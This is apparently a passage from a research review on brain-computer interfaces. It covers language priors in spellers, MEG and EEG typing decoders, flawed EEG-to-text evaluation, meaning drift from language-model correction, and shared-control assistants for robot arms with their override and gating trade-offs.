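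The multiplication also relies on the decoder reporting the strength of its evidence correctly. If the signal favours Tam by 200 to 1 but the decoder reports 4 to 1, the prior outweighs evidence that should have overridden it. If the decoder is overconfident, its mistakes override a prior that would have corrected them. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* describes current systems as poorly calibrated, with confidence scores that do not reliably separate right predictions from wrong ones. *Probabilistic Co-Control in Brain-Computer Interfaces* measures that separation, called resolution, alongside calibration error. A decoder that guesses at random has no resolution, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

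A language prior can also save time. In a P300 speller, characters flash on a screen, and the EEG shows a distinctive response roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after the character the user wants flashes. One response is too faint to rely on, so the speller repeats the flashes and adds up the evidence. *Simulated online typing performance in a cBCI using different language models*, by Memmott, Gaines and colleagues, simulated this kind of typing with EEG recorded from 24 adults. The simulated speller chose a character when its probability reached 80%, or after eight rounds at most. It typed 3.5 characters a minute with a language prior and 1.5 without one. Accuracy was 83% either way, because the speller collected more EEG data when it had no prior.

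A large language model did no better in that simulation than a simple table of character sequences. The test phrases averaged only 13 characters, which may have given the large model too little context. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* notes that simple models gain little from text beyond the last few characters. It reports that GPT-2, an early large language model, substantially improved spelling by predicting whole words.

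### Reading typed sentences from outside the skull

Brain2Qwerty, a decoder from Meta and several European research institutes, reads the brain activity that accompanies ordinary typing, which is much faster than 3.5 characters a minute. Its main measure is the character error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra characters as a percentage of the characters in the correct text. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) gives the average in the version published in *Nature Neuroscience* as 29% with MEG. *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* (The Decoder) gives it as 65% with EEG. In a 30-character sentence, those rates mean about nine errors with MEG and about 20 with EEG.

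Error rates varied widely between participants. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report of the same experiment, gives MEG error rates from 19% for the best participant to 45% for the worst. EEG error rates ranged from 61% to 71%, so even the best EEG participant did worse than the worst MEG participant.

All 35 volunteers were healthy, right-handed speakers of Spanish who could type accurately without seeing their hands. They read a sentence of five to eight words, then typed it from memory at about 152 characters a minute. The screen showed no letters as they typed, and they could not use backspace. For each key press, one network analysed half a second of brain activity, and a second used the context of the whole sentence. A language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia then adjusted the result towards likely letter sequences.

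These volunteers were moving their fingers, and the decoder seems to depend on that. When it chose a wrong letter, it tended to choose one close to the right key on the keyboard. Before the language model was applied, its error rate was 65% for keys pressed by mistake and 38% for correct key presses. Lévy and colleagues take this to mean that decoding suffers when a movement goes wrong. People who cannot move their hands may therefore get worse results. Their attempts at movement can still be enough for an implant. Dolan mentions one that decoded the attempted handwriting of a man with paralysed hands at 90 characters a minute, with an error rate below 6%. A study of healthy typists cannot show whether MEG can pick up such attempts as well as it picks up real key presses.

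Error rates were high for rare words, as in the example of Tam. The rate was 17% for determiners such as "the" and 68% for words absent from the training data. Lévy and colleagues measured both rates before adding the language model, so it did not cause the difference. The earlier networks had already learned which letters and words were common.

The language model also corrected the volunteers' typing errors. One person had memorised "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS" ("the benefit outweighs the risks") but typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", and the system produced the memorised sentence. It could recover what the person intended because the sentence was ordinary Spanish, but the same kind of correction would spoil an unusual name that the user had typed correctly.

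Brain2Qwerty's second version moved from Spanish to English and from memory for single letters towards the meaning of whole sentences. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) used 22,000 typed sentences from nine people, with ten hours of MEG from each. The average word error rate was 39%, or roughly three wrong words in a sentence of eight. The best participant's rate was 22%, based on the word accuracy reported in Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026), and half of that person's sentences had at most one wrong word. Word error rates can't be compared with character error rates, because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong. *Text Without Typing* puts the first version's word error rate at 43%, so the second version lowered it by only four percentage points.

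The amount of training data may matter more than design. Accuracy kept rising as training data increased and had not levelled off at the largest amount available. Training on all nine people together also cut the median word error rate by more than a quarter compared with training on each person alone, which could help new users who cannot sit through ten hours of recording. The need for a MEG scanner is harder to avoid, though The Decoder reports that half the sensors gave nearly full performance and that the team is looking to portable sensors that work at room temperature.

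A decoder that often misses the right word can still put it on a short list, which is useful to an assistant that can ask the user. *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) scored words by how well they fitted MEG recordings. The right word was among the ten best candidates 64% of the time, averaged so that common words did not dominate. Some words got informative scores but consistently ranked below the same other words, and a better rule for choosing among candidates improved accuracy without changing the brain features. This is a ranking task, so the 64% figure is weak evidence of how well the system would write free text.

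### Fluent text without a signal

Some decoders aim to turn EEG into text while a person reads or silently repeats a sentence. Their published scores can look impressive because of teacher forcing rather than the brain signal. Most of these models write one word at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it. In teacher forcing, the researcher replaces the model's earlier words with the correct ones before it predicts the next. This is a standard and sensible way to train a model, but in a test it reveals much of the answer. After "I would like a cup of", a language model can produce "tea" with no brain signal. In real use, nobody can supply the correct earlier words, because they are part of the message the system is trying to decode.

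Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, tested eight models on a widely used set of EEG recordings of people reading. When they replaced the EEG with random noise in both training and testing, the scores hardly changed. *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025) also uses noise to check whether such models learn from the EEG. Without teacher forcing, all the models did much worse, and the real EEG still gave them no clear advantage.

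The researchers therefore built a new benchmark, COFETT. Two participants read sentences and silently repeated them over eight days, and each sentence came up either four or 16 times. Repetition matters because EEG changes so much from day to day. Instead of comparing words, COFETT measures the correlation between a numerical summary of the EEG and a numerical summary of the sentence's meaning. The results for EEGPT, the model that did best on it, show the contrast:

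| Test | Real EEG | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Older recordings, with correct earlier words supplied: word overlap | 43.0% | 43.3% |
| Older recordings, without them: word overlap | 16.3% | 16.0% |
| COFETT, without them: correlation with meaning | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The last row is evidence that EEG carries some information about silently repeated sentences, but it is weak evidence for a usable device. A correlation of 0.17 is far too low for readable text, and the two participants were the most attentive of seven volunteers who had all completed five days of meditation training. The training and test recordings came from different sessions but shared sentences, and adding sentences from outside the test set did not improve the results further, so the model may have learned to recognise a limited set of sentences.

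Recordings of the same person on the same day resembled each other more than recordings from different days, but repeating the same sentence made recordings only slightly more alike. Zhang, Bao and colleagues estimate that a decoder would need about 700 repetitions of each sentence, some 40 times as many as they collected, to come close to machine translation. They got this figure by extending a straight line far beyond their data, and they acknowledge that each added repetition may help less than the one before.

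Brain2Qwerty passes an informal version of the noise test. Its MEG and EEG versions used the same design and similar sentences, so their error rates would have been similar if the output had come from the language prior alone. The error rates were 29% for MEG and 65% for EEG, and the gap must come largely from the signal. The EEG output also shows that a prior with little signal to constrain it can produce real Spanish words that have almost nothing to do with the original sentence. For "LA PRESENCIA DE LOS TIPOS IMPONE LOS RETOS" ("the presence of the types imposes the challenges"), the system wrote "LA DECLARADA DE LOS CELOS ERAN A LOS ACTOS".

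### When a correction changes the message

A designer can add a language model during decoding, as in the spellers above, or afterwards, as an editor of the finished text. *Large Language Models Integrated into Brain-Computer Interfaces for Communication and Control*, a review of nine studies, lists this editing separately from autocomplete and from "intent expansion", which turns a short input into a fuller message. In *Connecting a P300 speller to a large language model*, a simulated speller produces words with typical errors and a language model then corrects them. *Neural Spelling* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar step to refine letters decoded from the EEG of people writing by hand.

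Correcting noisy text risks intent drift, in which the corrected text is fluent but changes what the user meant. Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues measured this in an August 2026 preprint, according to Yesil Science's *AI changes the meaning of brain signals* (2026). They added simulated typing errors to messages and had 20 openly available language models clean them up, more than 4.2 million times. Some of the text came from message banking, in which people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, save phrases for when they can no longer speak. For these phrases, drift was 2.2% even when there were no errors to correct, and rose to 60.3% when 40% of the characters were wrong.

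The models' stated confidence was informative but much too high. Given one faithful and one unfaithful output, the faithful one had the higher confidence 83% of the time. Yet among outputs with at least 90% confidence, 28.4% were unfaithful. An assistant that trusted such a score would speak the message aloud, though the true chance of about 72% that it was faithful might justify asking the user first. Because the scores rank outputs fairly well, a designer could map each score to the accuracy observed at that score. The mapping would hold only while the error rate stayed the same, and that rate can change as brain signals drift.

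Cautious editing and abstaining both reduced drift, but even under the best policy, 18 of every 100 messages changed meaning. Once 20% to 30% of the characters were wrong, the models introduced fluent errors more often than they made useful repairs. Brain2Qwerty gets an average of 29% of characters wrong, which is within that range. However, its output has already been through a language model and its errors follow the keyboard layout, so a general-purpose editor might do better or worse on it.

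The exact drift rates depend on who judges the meaning. An ensemble of models agreed only moderately with the consensus of human raters (kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). A correction based on the ensemble lowered the overall drift rate from 31.4% to 28.3%, which doesn't change the main finding.

Standard error rates would not capture much of this. If "do not call Tam" loses its "not", only one word in four is wrong, but the message means the opposite. Some of the sentences in which Brain2Qwerty's second version got at most one word wrong could have the same problem. Most of those errors may be harmless, but a word error rate cannot show how many are.

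An error is easier to catch when it garbles the text than when it produces a fluent message the user didn't intend. A carer who reads "cxll Tqm" can see that something went wrong and ask, but would have no reason to question "call Tom".

### Why a prior can be safe in one design and risky in another

The same team's second preprint seems to point the other way. According to Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026), Gorenshtein and colleagues re-decoded the recorded EEG from 3,373 P300-speller selections by 47 people with ALS, using 25 language priors. These ranged from statistics on five-character sequences to a model with 46.7 billion parameters. On average, the prior accounted for 8.6% of the change in the final probabilities, and the brain signal for the rest. The median was 2.9%, which suggests that the prior mattered a great deal in a minority of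 cases and very little in most.

In 4.4% of selections, the combined system chose the right character where the brain signal alone would have missed it. The findings are mostly reassuring for this kind of speller, although Yesil Science presents them as a warning about who is really speaking. But the 4.4% leaves out cases like Tam's, in which the prior overrides a correct signal. The prior's influence also depends on how much brain data the speller collects before it chooses. In the simulation by Memmott and colleagues, the prior let the speller stop collecting data sooner, so it chose each letter with less evidence from the user.

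The two studies measure different designs. A speller that combines a prior with the evidence for each letter accounts for how strong that evidence is. If the signal favours the "a" in Tam by 1,000 to 1 and the prior favours Tom by 50 to 1, the probability of Tam is 95%. An editor that receives only the finished text has no information about whether the "a" was nearly certain or as likely wrong as right, so it has to treat every letter as equally doubtful.

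A calculation shows what follows from that. Let e be the share of characters that are wrong, and suppose that a wrong character is equally likely to be any of the other 25 letters. The chance of seeing an "a" is 1 − e if the user meant Tam and e ÷ 25 if they meant Tom. The odds on Tam are then

(1 − e) ÷ (e ÷ 25) × 1/50

When 10% of characters are wrong, this gives Tam a probability of 82%, and a rational editor leaves the name alone. The probability falls to 67% at a 20% error rate, 54% at 30%, and 43% at 40%, at which point the editor changes Tam to Tom. It makes the same change for every user who writes "Tam" at that error rate, including those whose signal was clear. Real language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it explains why drift should rise steeply with the error rate even when an editor reasons well.

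The editor can also rewrite a whole sentence at once, while a speller's prior affects one letter at a time, and the user can see each letter before choosing the next. Even so, a prior that changes 4.4% of letters will change more than one letter, on average, in a 30-letter message, though in these cases the changes were improvements.

Some systems fall between the two designs. *Text Without Typing* describes the second version of Brain2Qwerty, in which a language model trained for the task corrects the decoded characters and also receives a summary of the brain activity for each word. The model therefore has some of the evidence that a text-only editor lacks. The practical lesson for designers is to pass on the decoder's probabilities along with its best guess, and to keep the original letters visible beside any suggested rewrite.

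### What recordings leave out

Nobody in these studies could respond to the output. The first Brain2Qwerty volunteers never saw what the system decoded from their typing, and the drift study simulated its errors, so there was no user to object. A live user who sees "Tom" instead of "Tam" can delete it, spell the name again more carefully, or write "my friend Tam from school" to give the language model more context. The man in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* rated each decoded sentence himself and could correct it on screen. Offline data cannot distinguish drift that a user would notice and spend time correcting from drift that would go unnoticed and misrepresent what they meant to say.

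Live use can also create problems. A tired user may accept a sentence that is nearly right because fixing it takes too much effort, and the frustration of repeated errors may change the brain signal. Memmott and colleagues drew their simulated trials at random from earlier recordings, so fatigue and frustration did not build up between the first attempt at a letter and the eighth. The volunteers who typed for Brain2Qwerty had memorised their sentences, which gave the researchers a correct answer to score against. Someone composing a message may change their mind halfway through, leaving no fixed answer to use for scoring.

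Recordings are least informative about asking the user questions, because they contain no replies to questions that nobody asked. A researcher who wants to test an assistant's questions offline has to invent the answers and assume how often the decoder would read them correctly.

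## Experiments in which people and machines share control

A user steering a robot arm live can see where it is heading and correct its course, so the assistant soon gets evidence if it has guessed the wrong goal. But the assistant has to guess when the user is only partway through the movement.

### Inferring a goal from part of a movement

The assistant starts with a list of candidate goals, usually objects that a camera has found. Each time the user pushes a joystick, or a decoder outputs a direction, the assistant scores how well that input fits each goal. Most methods assume that people are roughly efficient, so a push that would be a detour on the way to the cup counts against the cup. The likelihood falls exponentially with the cost of the detour:

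P(input | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The designer sets β high for a user who steers precisely and low for one whose input is noisy. The assistant then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal, and it helps more as one goal becomes more likely than the others.

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost that depends mainly on the angle, in radians, between the user's push and the straight line to the goal. The angle has a weight of 0.7, and the cost is multiplied by β, which is set to 10. Suppose the user is equally likely to want the cup or the glass, and the push points 10 degrees away from the cup and 30 degrees away from the glass. The difference is 0.349 radians, so, counting only the angle, the push is exp(10 × 0.7 × 0.349), or about 11.5, times as likely if the user wants the cup.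 That raises the probability of the cup from 50% to 92%.

A second identical push would raise the probability above 99% if the assistant treated the two pushes as independent. Pushes often aren't independent, because a tremor or a drifting decoder can produce many in the same direction within a second. Farhadi and colleagues smooth the probabilities over time, which reduces this effect, and calibrate them on recorded movements with known goals. In 194 test movements, the most probable goal was correct 75% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91% halfway and 99% at three-quarters.

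An assistant that helps control a robot arm should not treat the arm's own motion as evidence of the user's goal. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants the cup, and moves the arm towards it. If it then infers the goal from the arm's new position, the cup looks more likely, the arm moves closer still, and the user's input hardly matters. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) avoids this loop by calculating the probabilities only from what the user did at each point.

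### Policy blending

In 2013 the roboticists Dragan and Srinivasa described a general rule, policy blending, that covers many earlier systems. The assistant works out its own command for the most likely goal and averages it with the user's:

command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × assistant's command

At α = 0 the user has full control, and at α = 1 the assistant does. In most versions α rises with the assistant's confidence. In the special case where α jumps from 0 to 1, the assistant takes over completely once it is sure. Javdani and colleagues tested a version in which confidence is zero until the robot's hand comes within a set distance of a target, then rises as the hand gets closer.

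According to Javdani and colleagues, Dragan and Srinivasa's user study found that people were more satisfied when help made the task faster, even if it left them with less control.

Averaging the user's and the assistant's commands can fail even when both are sensible. If the user steers right to avoid a vase and the assistant steers left, the averaged command leads straight into it. Blending also does little until the assistant is fairly sure of the user's goal. When people used a blended controller to line up a fork with a piece of food, it provided assistance for only 31% of the time, and its confidence took an average of 29 seconds to reach the threshold for helping.

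### Helping before the goal is certain

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) introduced a practical way to find moves that suit several goals at once, such as reaching towards a cup and a glass that stand side by side. It approximates the solution of a POMDP with a hidden goal by choosing the move with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of a move = Σ P(goal) × (cost of making the move now and then finishing as well as possible for that goal)

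Suppose the arm would need six more seconds after moving forward, whichever object the user wants. After turning towards the cup, it would need 5.5 seconds if they want the cup and 8 if they want the glass. If there is a 70% chance that they want the cup, the expected time after turning is 0.7 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.25 seconds, so going forward is better. Turning is better only if the chance is above 80%.

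The method is called hindsight optimization because it plans as if the goal will be known from the next step onwards. Under that assumption, gathering information about the goal has no value, so the assistant never asks a question or makes a move just to learn more. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the user keeps steering, which supplies evidence without the assistant asking for it. They also cite earlier findings that people get frustrated when a machine keeps questioning them. The assumption is weaker for a user whose signal is faint or intermittent.

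Their first experiment compared hindsight optimization with blending. Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. With hindsight optimization, they were faster and moved the joysticks less, but felt less in control. One participant who had become faster with it wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". The average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), but with so few people, the difference from neutral was not statistically significant.

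The recorded movements suggest why users disagreed about the method. Some of those who liked it let the robot do most of the work and only corrected its course. Those who preferred blending often opposed the robot's movements. The team calculated what the robot would have done for one of these users if it had known the goal, and the user's input sometimes opposed that too. The robot was approaching the right object but in a way the user did not want, so a better estimate of the goal would not have fixed the problem.

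The preference changed in the second experiment, which used a harder task. 23 able-bodied people used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions at a time, so they had to keep switching modes, as users of assistive arms do. More people got the bite they wanted with hindsight optimization than with blending or no help, and participants preferred it to blending. Many said the robot helped most early on, when it turned the fork and brought it near all three bites. The experiment also tested full autonomy, but the robot then chose the bite itself, so its success rate is weak evidence of whether people got what they wanted.

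### Learned assistance

Reddy and colleagues (2018) built an assistant that doesn't need a list of possible goals. A neural network learns the value of each move in a given situation by trial and error while a person operates the controls. The assistant rules out moves that fall too far below the best one, then picks the remaining move closest to the user's. Suppose the network values moving left at 10, forward at 9.2 and right at 4, and the designer allows moves worth up to 10% less than the best. If the user pushes right, the assistant moves the arm forward, since that is the closest acceptable move.

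This keeps the assistant close to the user's input but produces no explicit goal probability p, so the assistant cannot use the thresholds for asking a question. *Robot Trajectron V2* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) adds that such methods usually need many hours of people's time for training.

BRACE, the system of Farhadi and colleagues, brings the goal probabilities back and trains them together with the assistance. One network estimates the goal, another sets α from all the goal probabilities and the surroundings, and the success or failure of the movement adjusts both. The team compared it with four alternatives in 12 people, who used a game controller to steer a cursor past obstacles:

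| Type of help | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 8.4 s |
| User sets α by hand | 86.8% | 4.5 s |
| Reddy and colleagues' method | 89.8% | 5.6 s |
| Assistant steps in only when its move is better | 92.5% | 5.1 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.3 s |

Participants also rated BRACE highest overall, though a few preferred no help. The screen showed them which goal the system had inferred and how much it was helping, and the researchers attribute much of the high satisfaction to this display. The ratings therefore don't isolate the effect of the training method.

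Using all the probabilities is better than using only the top guess when different goals call for different amounts of help. Suppose the ideal α is 0.8 for the cup and 0.2 for the glass, and the cup is 70% likely. An assistant that acts on its best guess sets α to 0.8 and has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.6², or 0.108. Setting α to the probability-weighted average, 0.62, reduces that to 0.076. Farhadi and colleagues present this advantage as a theorem, but their expression compares BRACE with a system that already knows the goal, not with one that acts on its best guess.

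The BRACE paper also argues that an assistant should help less when the goal is uncertain. In the experiment, the level of assistance, α, rose from about 0.28 at the start of a movement to 0.74 later on. Hindsight optimization helps from the start, but it offers a different kind of help. BRACE adds a push towards one goal, which is harmful if the goal is wrong. Hindsight optimization looks for a move that suits several goals, and where no such move exists, it also holds back.

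Farhadi and colleagues found that goal probabilities trained on their own could be well calibrated and still lead to help at the wrong moments. In a separate comparison, training them together with the assistance raised the success rate from 81.5% to 94.9%. But joint training rewards probabilities that lead to good steering, whether or not they stay calibrated. A designer who wants to use these probabilities to decide when the assistant should ask the user a question would have to check their calibration again after training, or keep a second estimate for that purpose.

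### When the user changes their mind

If a user who has been steering towards a cup suddenly swerves, the swerve may be noise or a new intention. An assistant that filters out such swerves will sometimes take people where they no longer want to go, while one that follows them all gives little protection against noise.

Robot Trajectron V2 combines the user's command with a learned expectation of how people move, much as a speller combines a brain signal with a language prior. It predicts several possible paths and favours those that fit the command, which avoids averaging a left turn with a right turn. It also rules out commands that would cause a collision.

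Twenty-six people used the method to steer a simulated robot between obstacles with a keyboard. They reached the goal without a collision in 97.3% of trials, and 19 preferred the method to the alternatives. Only one preferred a system that combined the goal inference from hindsight optimization with simple attracting and repelling forces. Participants called that system "too aggressive" and felt unsafe with it, although it collided about as often as the robot did with no help. The forces may have caused this reaction, so it is weak evidence against hindsight optimization itself.

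In the remaining 2.7% of trials, participants ran out of key presses. In some of these, the assistant blocked the route they wanted or held the robot near the wrong goal. Song and colleagues had trained it on paths from a planning program because they could not collect enough from people, and they think this made it resist routes the program would not take. The expectations it learned penalised unusual movements, as a language prior penalises unusual names.

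The researchers then tested the system on two monkeys with brain implants, whose signals were much noisier than a keyboard's. With a fixed obstacle, the system's help raised the success rate from 42.0% to 71.5%. With an obstacle that appeared partway through, tested in one monkey, help raised it from 57.1% to 79.4%. But when the target itself moved partway through, help lowered that monkey's success rate from 79.7% to 67.4%. In many of the failures, the monkey turned after the system had already assigned a high probability to the old target, and the system overrode the turn.

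Most methods for inferring a user's goal, including the one used by Javdani and colleagues, assume that the goal stays the same throughout a movement, so evidence for the old goal keeps counting after the user has dropped it. A designer can instead allow for a small chance at each step that the goal has changed. Older evidence then counts for less, which makes the system respond more to a late change of direction, but also to late noise.

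### The UCLA copilots

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, tested shared autonomy with EEG at the University of California, Los Angeles. Three of their four participants had no motor impairment. The fourth was paralysed from the waist down and gave commands by trying to move their legs. A neural network extracted features from the EEG. A Kalman filter then converted these features into a direction and speed, combining each new reading with a prediction from earlier ones.

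Eye movements can contaminate EEG, so a decoder might follow the user's gaze rather than the movement they are attempting. To prevent this, the team trained the decoder with prompts such as "Left Leg" that could appear at any of eight positions, so that gaze direction did not indicate the attempted movement. The trained network's features did not reliably predict the target's position, which suggests the decoder was not simply tracking the eyes.

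In the cursor task, participants had 24 seconds to reach one of eight targets and stay on it for half a second. A copilot trained by reinforcement learning helped steer the cursor. According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the copilot increased the target hit rate 2.1-fold on average for the participants without paralysis and 3.9-fold for the paralysed participant.

The second copilot worked with a robot arm. A camera located four blocks and four crosses on a table, and the user's EEG moved the arm above them. When the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of an available block or cross, it picked up or put down a block automatically. In the simpler version of the task, participants had to move one block to one cross:

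| Participant | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Not paralysed, first | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Not paralysed, second | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Not paralysed, third | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In the longer version, participants moved all four blocks in a set order. The paralysed participant took about six and a half minutes with the copilot, and UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he could not complete the task without it. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives his success rate as 93%. He made seven attempts with four blocks each, so this probably means 26 of 28 blocks ended up in the right place.

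That is far better than 10 out of 32, even though the longer task looks harder. He probably did better because he could correct his mistakes. A single-block trial ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of movement. In the longer task, he could pick up a misplaced block and try again.

The copilot handled the final approach and the grip, which is why all four participants did better with it, but it had no information about which block the user was supposed to move. If an arm wandered at random, always completed a move, and was equally likely to end up at any block and any cross, it would get both right one time in 16, or on average twice in 32 trials. The paralysed participant managed ten, and chance alone would produce a result that good less than once in 10,000 experiments, so his brain signal helped to choose the block and the cross. Running the copilot on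 random signals, like the noise tests of EEG-to-text models, would measure his contribution more exactly.

The rule for picking up blocks has its own Midas touch problem, because passing the arm over a block counts as a command to pick it up. This caused little trouble when neighbouring blocks were at least 12 centimetres apart, but objects on a kitchen table are closer together. For four of the paralysed participant's seven longer attempts, the team used a stricter rule that also depended on the arm's direction of travel. Under that rule, the arm twice failed to put a block down on a cross it had reached and once picked up the wrong block.

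The study shows that the approach can work for a paralysed person, but not how often. Two other paraplegic volunteers did not continue after the first day because the EEG signal from their attempted leg movements was too weak. Other movements might have worked better, but the team did not look for any. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the neuroengineer Eduardo Fernández calls the study a preliminary proof of concept and notes that its tasks did not simulate daily life.

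### Wishes that are not on the list

The UCLA arm copilot searched the camera image for a "small cube" and a "cross". The software can find other objects, but only if someone names them first. If the user wanted a pen lying next to a block, the copilot could not pick up the pen, and might grab the block when the arm came close to it.

Goal inference makes this problem hard to notice because it only compares the listed goals with each other. In the earlier example, a push that pointed 10 degrees away from the cup and 30 degrees away from the glass made the cup 92% likely. If the push points 40 degrees away from the cup and 60 degrees away from the glass, the user is probably reaching for something else, but the cup still comes out 92% likely because the difference is still 20 degrees.

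An extra option for "something else" can fix this. Suppose it starts out as likely as the other two and fits every push as well as a goal 25 degrees away from the push's direction would. After the first push, the cup is 80% likely. After the second, the cup is 14% likely and "something else" is 85% likely, so the assistant can stop helping or ask. The designer has to choose the angle, and it must be larger for a user whose pushes are noisy, or the assistant will treat every shaky push as a sign that the user wants something else.

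A language model can also build the list from what is in front of the user. Shiinoki and colleagues tested this in *Human intention inference with a large language model can enhance brain-computer interface control*. Their model combined brain signals, eye movements and the screen's content to infer which posts a person wanted to select on a social network. It was 79% accurate on average in the 11 of 20 participants whose brain signals responded, and it outperformed conventional decoders. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the screen context, one of the signals or the model's background knowledge.

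The 79% figure excludes nearly half the participants, so a new user could not count on it. If the assistant in the first cup example assigned a probability of 79% to a goal, it should still ask before acting. The background knowledge carries the same risk as a language prior for someone with unusual tastes. The list of posts can change from moment to moment, but the user may still want something that is not on the screen.

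### Overriding the user, or leaving them without control

The main objection to shared autonomy is that the machine may act on its prediction instead of what the person wants. Examples from the experiments include the monkey that turned towards a new target and the people whose keyboard commands the assistant blocked. Frequent overriding without a clear reason frustrates people and reduces their trust, according to the 2025 review by Farhadi and colleagues.

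Supporters of shared control reply that a person who cannot make the arm do anything useful has little autonomy to lose. In University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), a member of the UCLA team argues that a copilot could let people do everyday tasks for which they now depend on carers. Javdani and colleagues cite interviews in which users of assistive arms said they generally did not try to eat with them because it took too much effort, so leaving these users in full control means that someone else has to feed them.

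Which argument is stronger depends on how well the user can manage alone. The paralysed participant at UCLA failed all 32 single-block trials without help, so he had almost no successful control for the copilot to override. The monkey reached the moved target nearly 80% of the time by itself, and the help did harm. The two grasping and feeding experiments fit the same pattern, since people were more willing to give up some control when the task was hard. Even for a user who can do little alone, the reply justifies help only if the user can stop or correct it. With the copilot, the paralysed participant still failed 22 of the 32 single-block trials, and his later success probably depended on being able to move a block again.

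Letting users decide how much help to accept would answer part of the objection. In the BRACE experiment, people who set α themselves succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 98% when the system set it and 72% with no help, so they kept most of the benefit. However, they used a game controller that had spare controls. Someone who steers by EEG would have to adjust the help through the same unreliable signal, or choose a level beforehand with a carer's assistance.

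The experiments included almost none of the people for whom this trade-off matters most. Javdani and colleagues tested experienced roboticists and able-bodied volunteers, and participants in the BRACE and Robot Trajectron V2 studies used a game controller or a keyboard. The one paralysed participant at UCLA had lost the use of his legs but not his arms. In nearly all these studies, researchers also told people which goal to pursue or let them choose from a few, and the goal stayed fixed for the whole trial. Participants could not switch partway through from reaching for a cup to opening a window, for example. The closest test of such a change of mind involved a single monkey.

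## Experiments on triggering an action and undoing it

A person steering a robot arm can correct its course as it moves, but many commands are single events, such as selecting a letter, gripping a cup or sending a message. For these, the assistant has to judge whether a brief change in the signal is a command. Designers can prevent mistakes with a gate that blocks fleeting signals. They can also have the assistant undo an action when the user's brain activity suggests it was wrong.

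### Gates that block fleeting signals

Dwell time, the usual remedy for the Midas touch problem in gaze control, also works with muscle and brain signals. A decoder for these signals typically analyses a short window of the recording several times a second. The system carries out a command only when the decoder detects it in several windows in a row.

Suppose a decoder mistakes 5% of the windows recorded at rest for a command, and a gate triggers the action only after three command windows in a row. If errors were independent, any three consecutive windows at rest would all be misread about once in 8,000 times (0.05³). The gate would also block some real commands, because a decoder that recognises a command in 90% of windows would get three in a row right only 73% of the time. In practice, errors come in bursts, because neighbouring windows overlap and a single twitch can spoil several of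 them, so a designer who assumes independence will see more false activations than expected.

Using separate thresholds for starting and stopping, known as hysteresis, keeps small changes in a score from repeatedly triggering and undoing an action. With a single threshold of 0.7, a score that moves between 0.68 and 0.72 starts and stops the arm repeatedly. If the arm starts only above 0.8 and stops only below 0.5, the same changes neither start nor stop it. However, the arm also starts and stops later. A late stop can be dangerous, which is another reason to give "stop" its own fixed path.

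A user can confirm or correct what a system decodes from one input by using a second input. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man who sees his decoded text on a screen after each word. He can correct errors with his gaze or with a cursor that he moves by brain activity before he chooses to have the sentence spoken aloud.

Adding a channel such as EEG can make some predictions worse, though, even if it helps on average. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) measures the value of EEG for each prediction as the loss (the penalty for an inaccurate prediction) without EEG minus the loss with it. A negative value means EEG made the prediction worse. The method also checks whether an improvement depends on EEG from the right moment or would also appear with mismatched recordings.

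### Collecting evidence until one letter is likely enough

The gates above fix how long a signal must last. A P300 speller can instead fix how probable a character must be before it is selected, and let the time vary. Suppose the speller offers 28 equally likely characters, and each round of flashes triples the odds of the right one. Those odds start at 1 to 27 and reach 9 to 1 (90%) after five rounds and 27 to 1 (96%) after six. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% therefore adds only one round, from five to six.

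If a language prior gives the right letter a one-in-three chance, two rounds are enough to reach the 80% limit and four to reach the 95% limit. In practice, the strength of the evidence varies between rounds and some rounds favour a wrong letter, so the speller keeps a running total of the evidence instead of counting rounds.

The speller that Memmott and colleagues simulated also had a time limit, after which it typed the most likely letter even if that letter was still doubtful. Showing the two or three most likely letters instead would be safer. A speller that can choose only among letters may also type one when the user has looked away, because it has no option for "no letter". Adding that option would help, much as a "something else" option helps a robotic arm that infers goals.

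### Deciding when to start, apart from what to do

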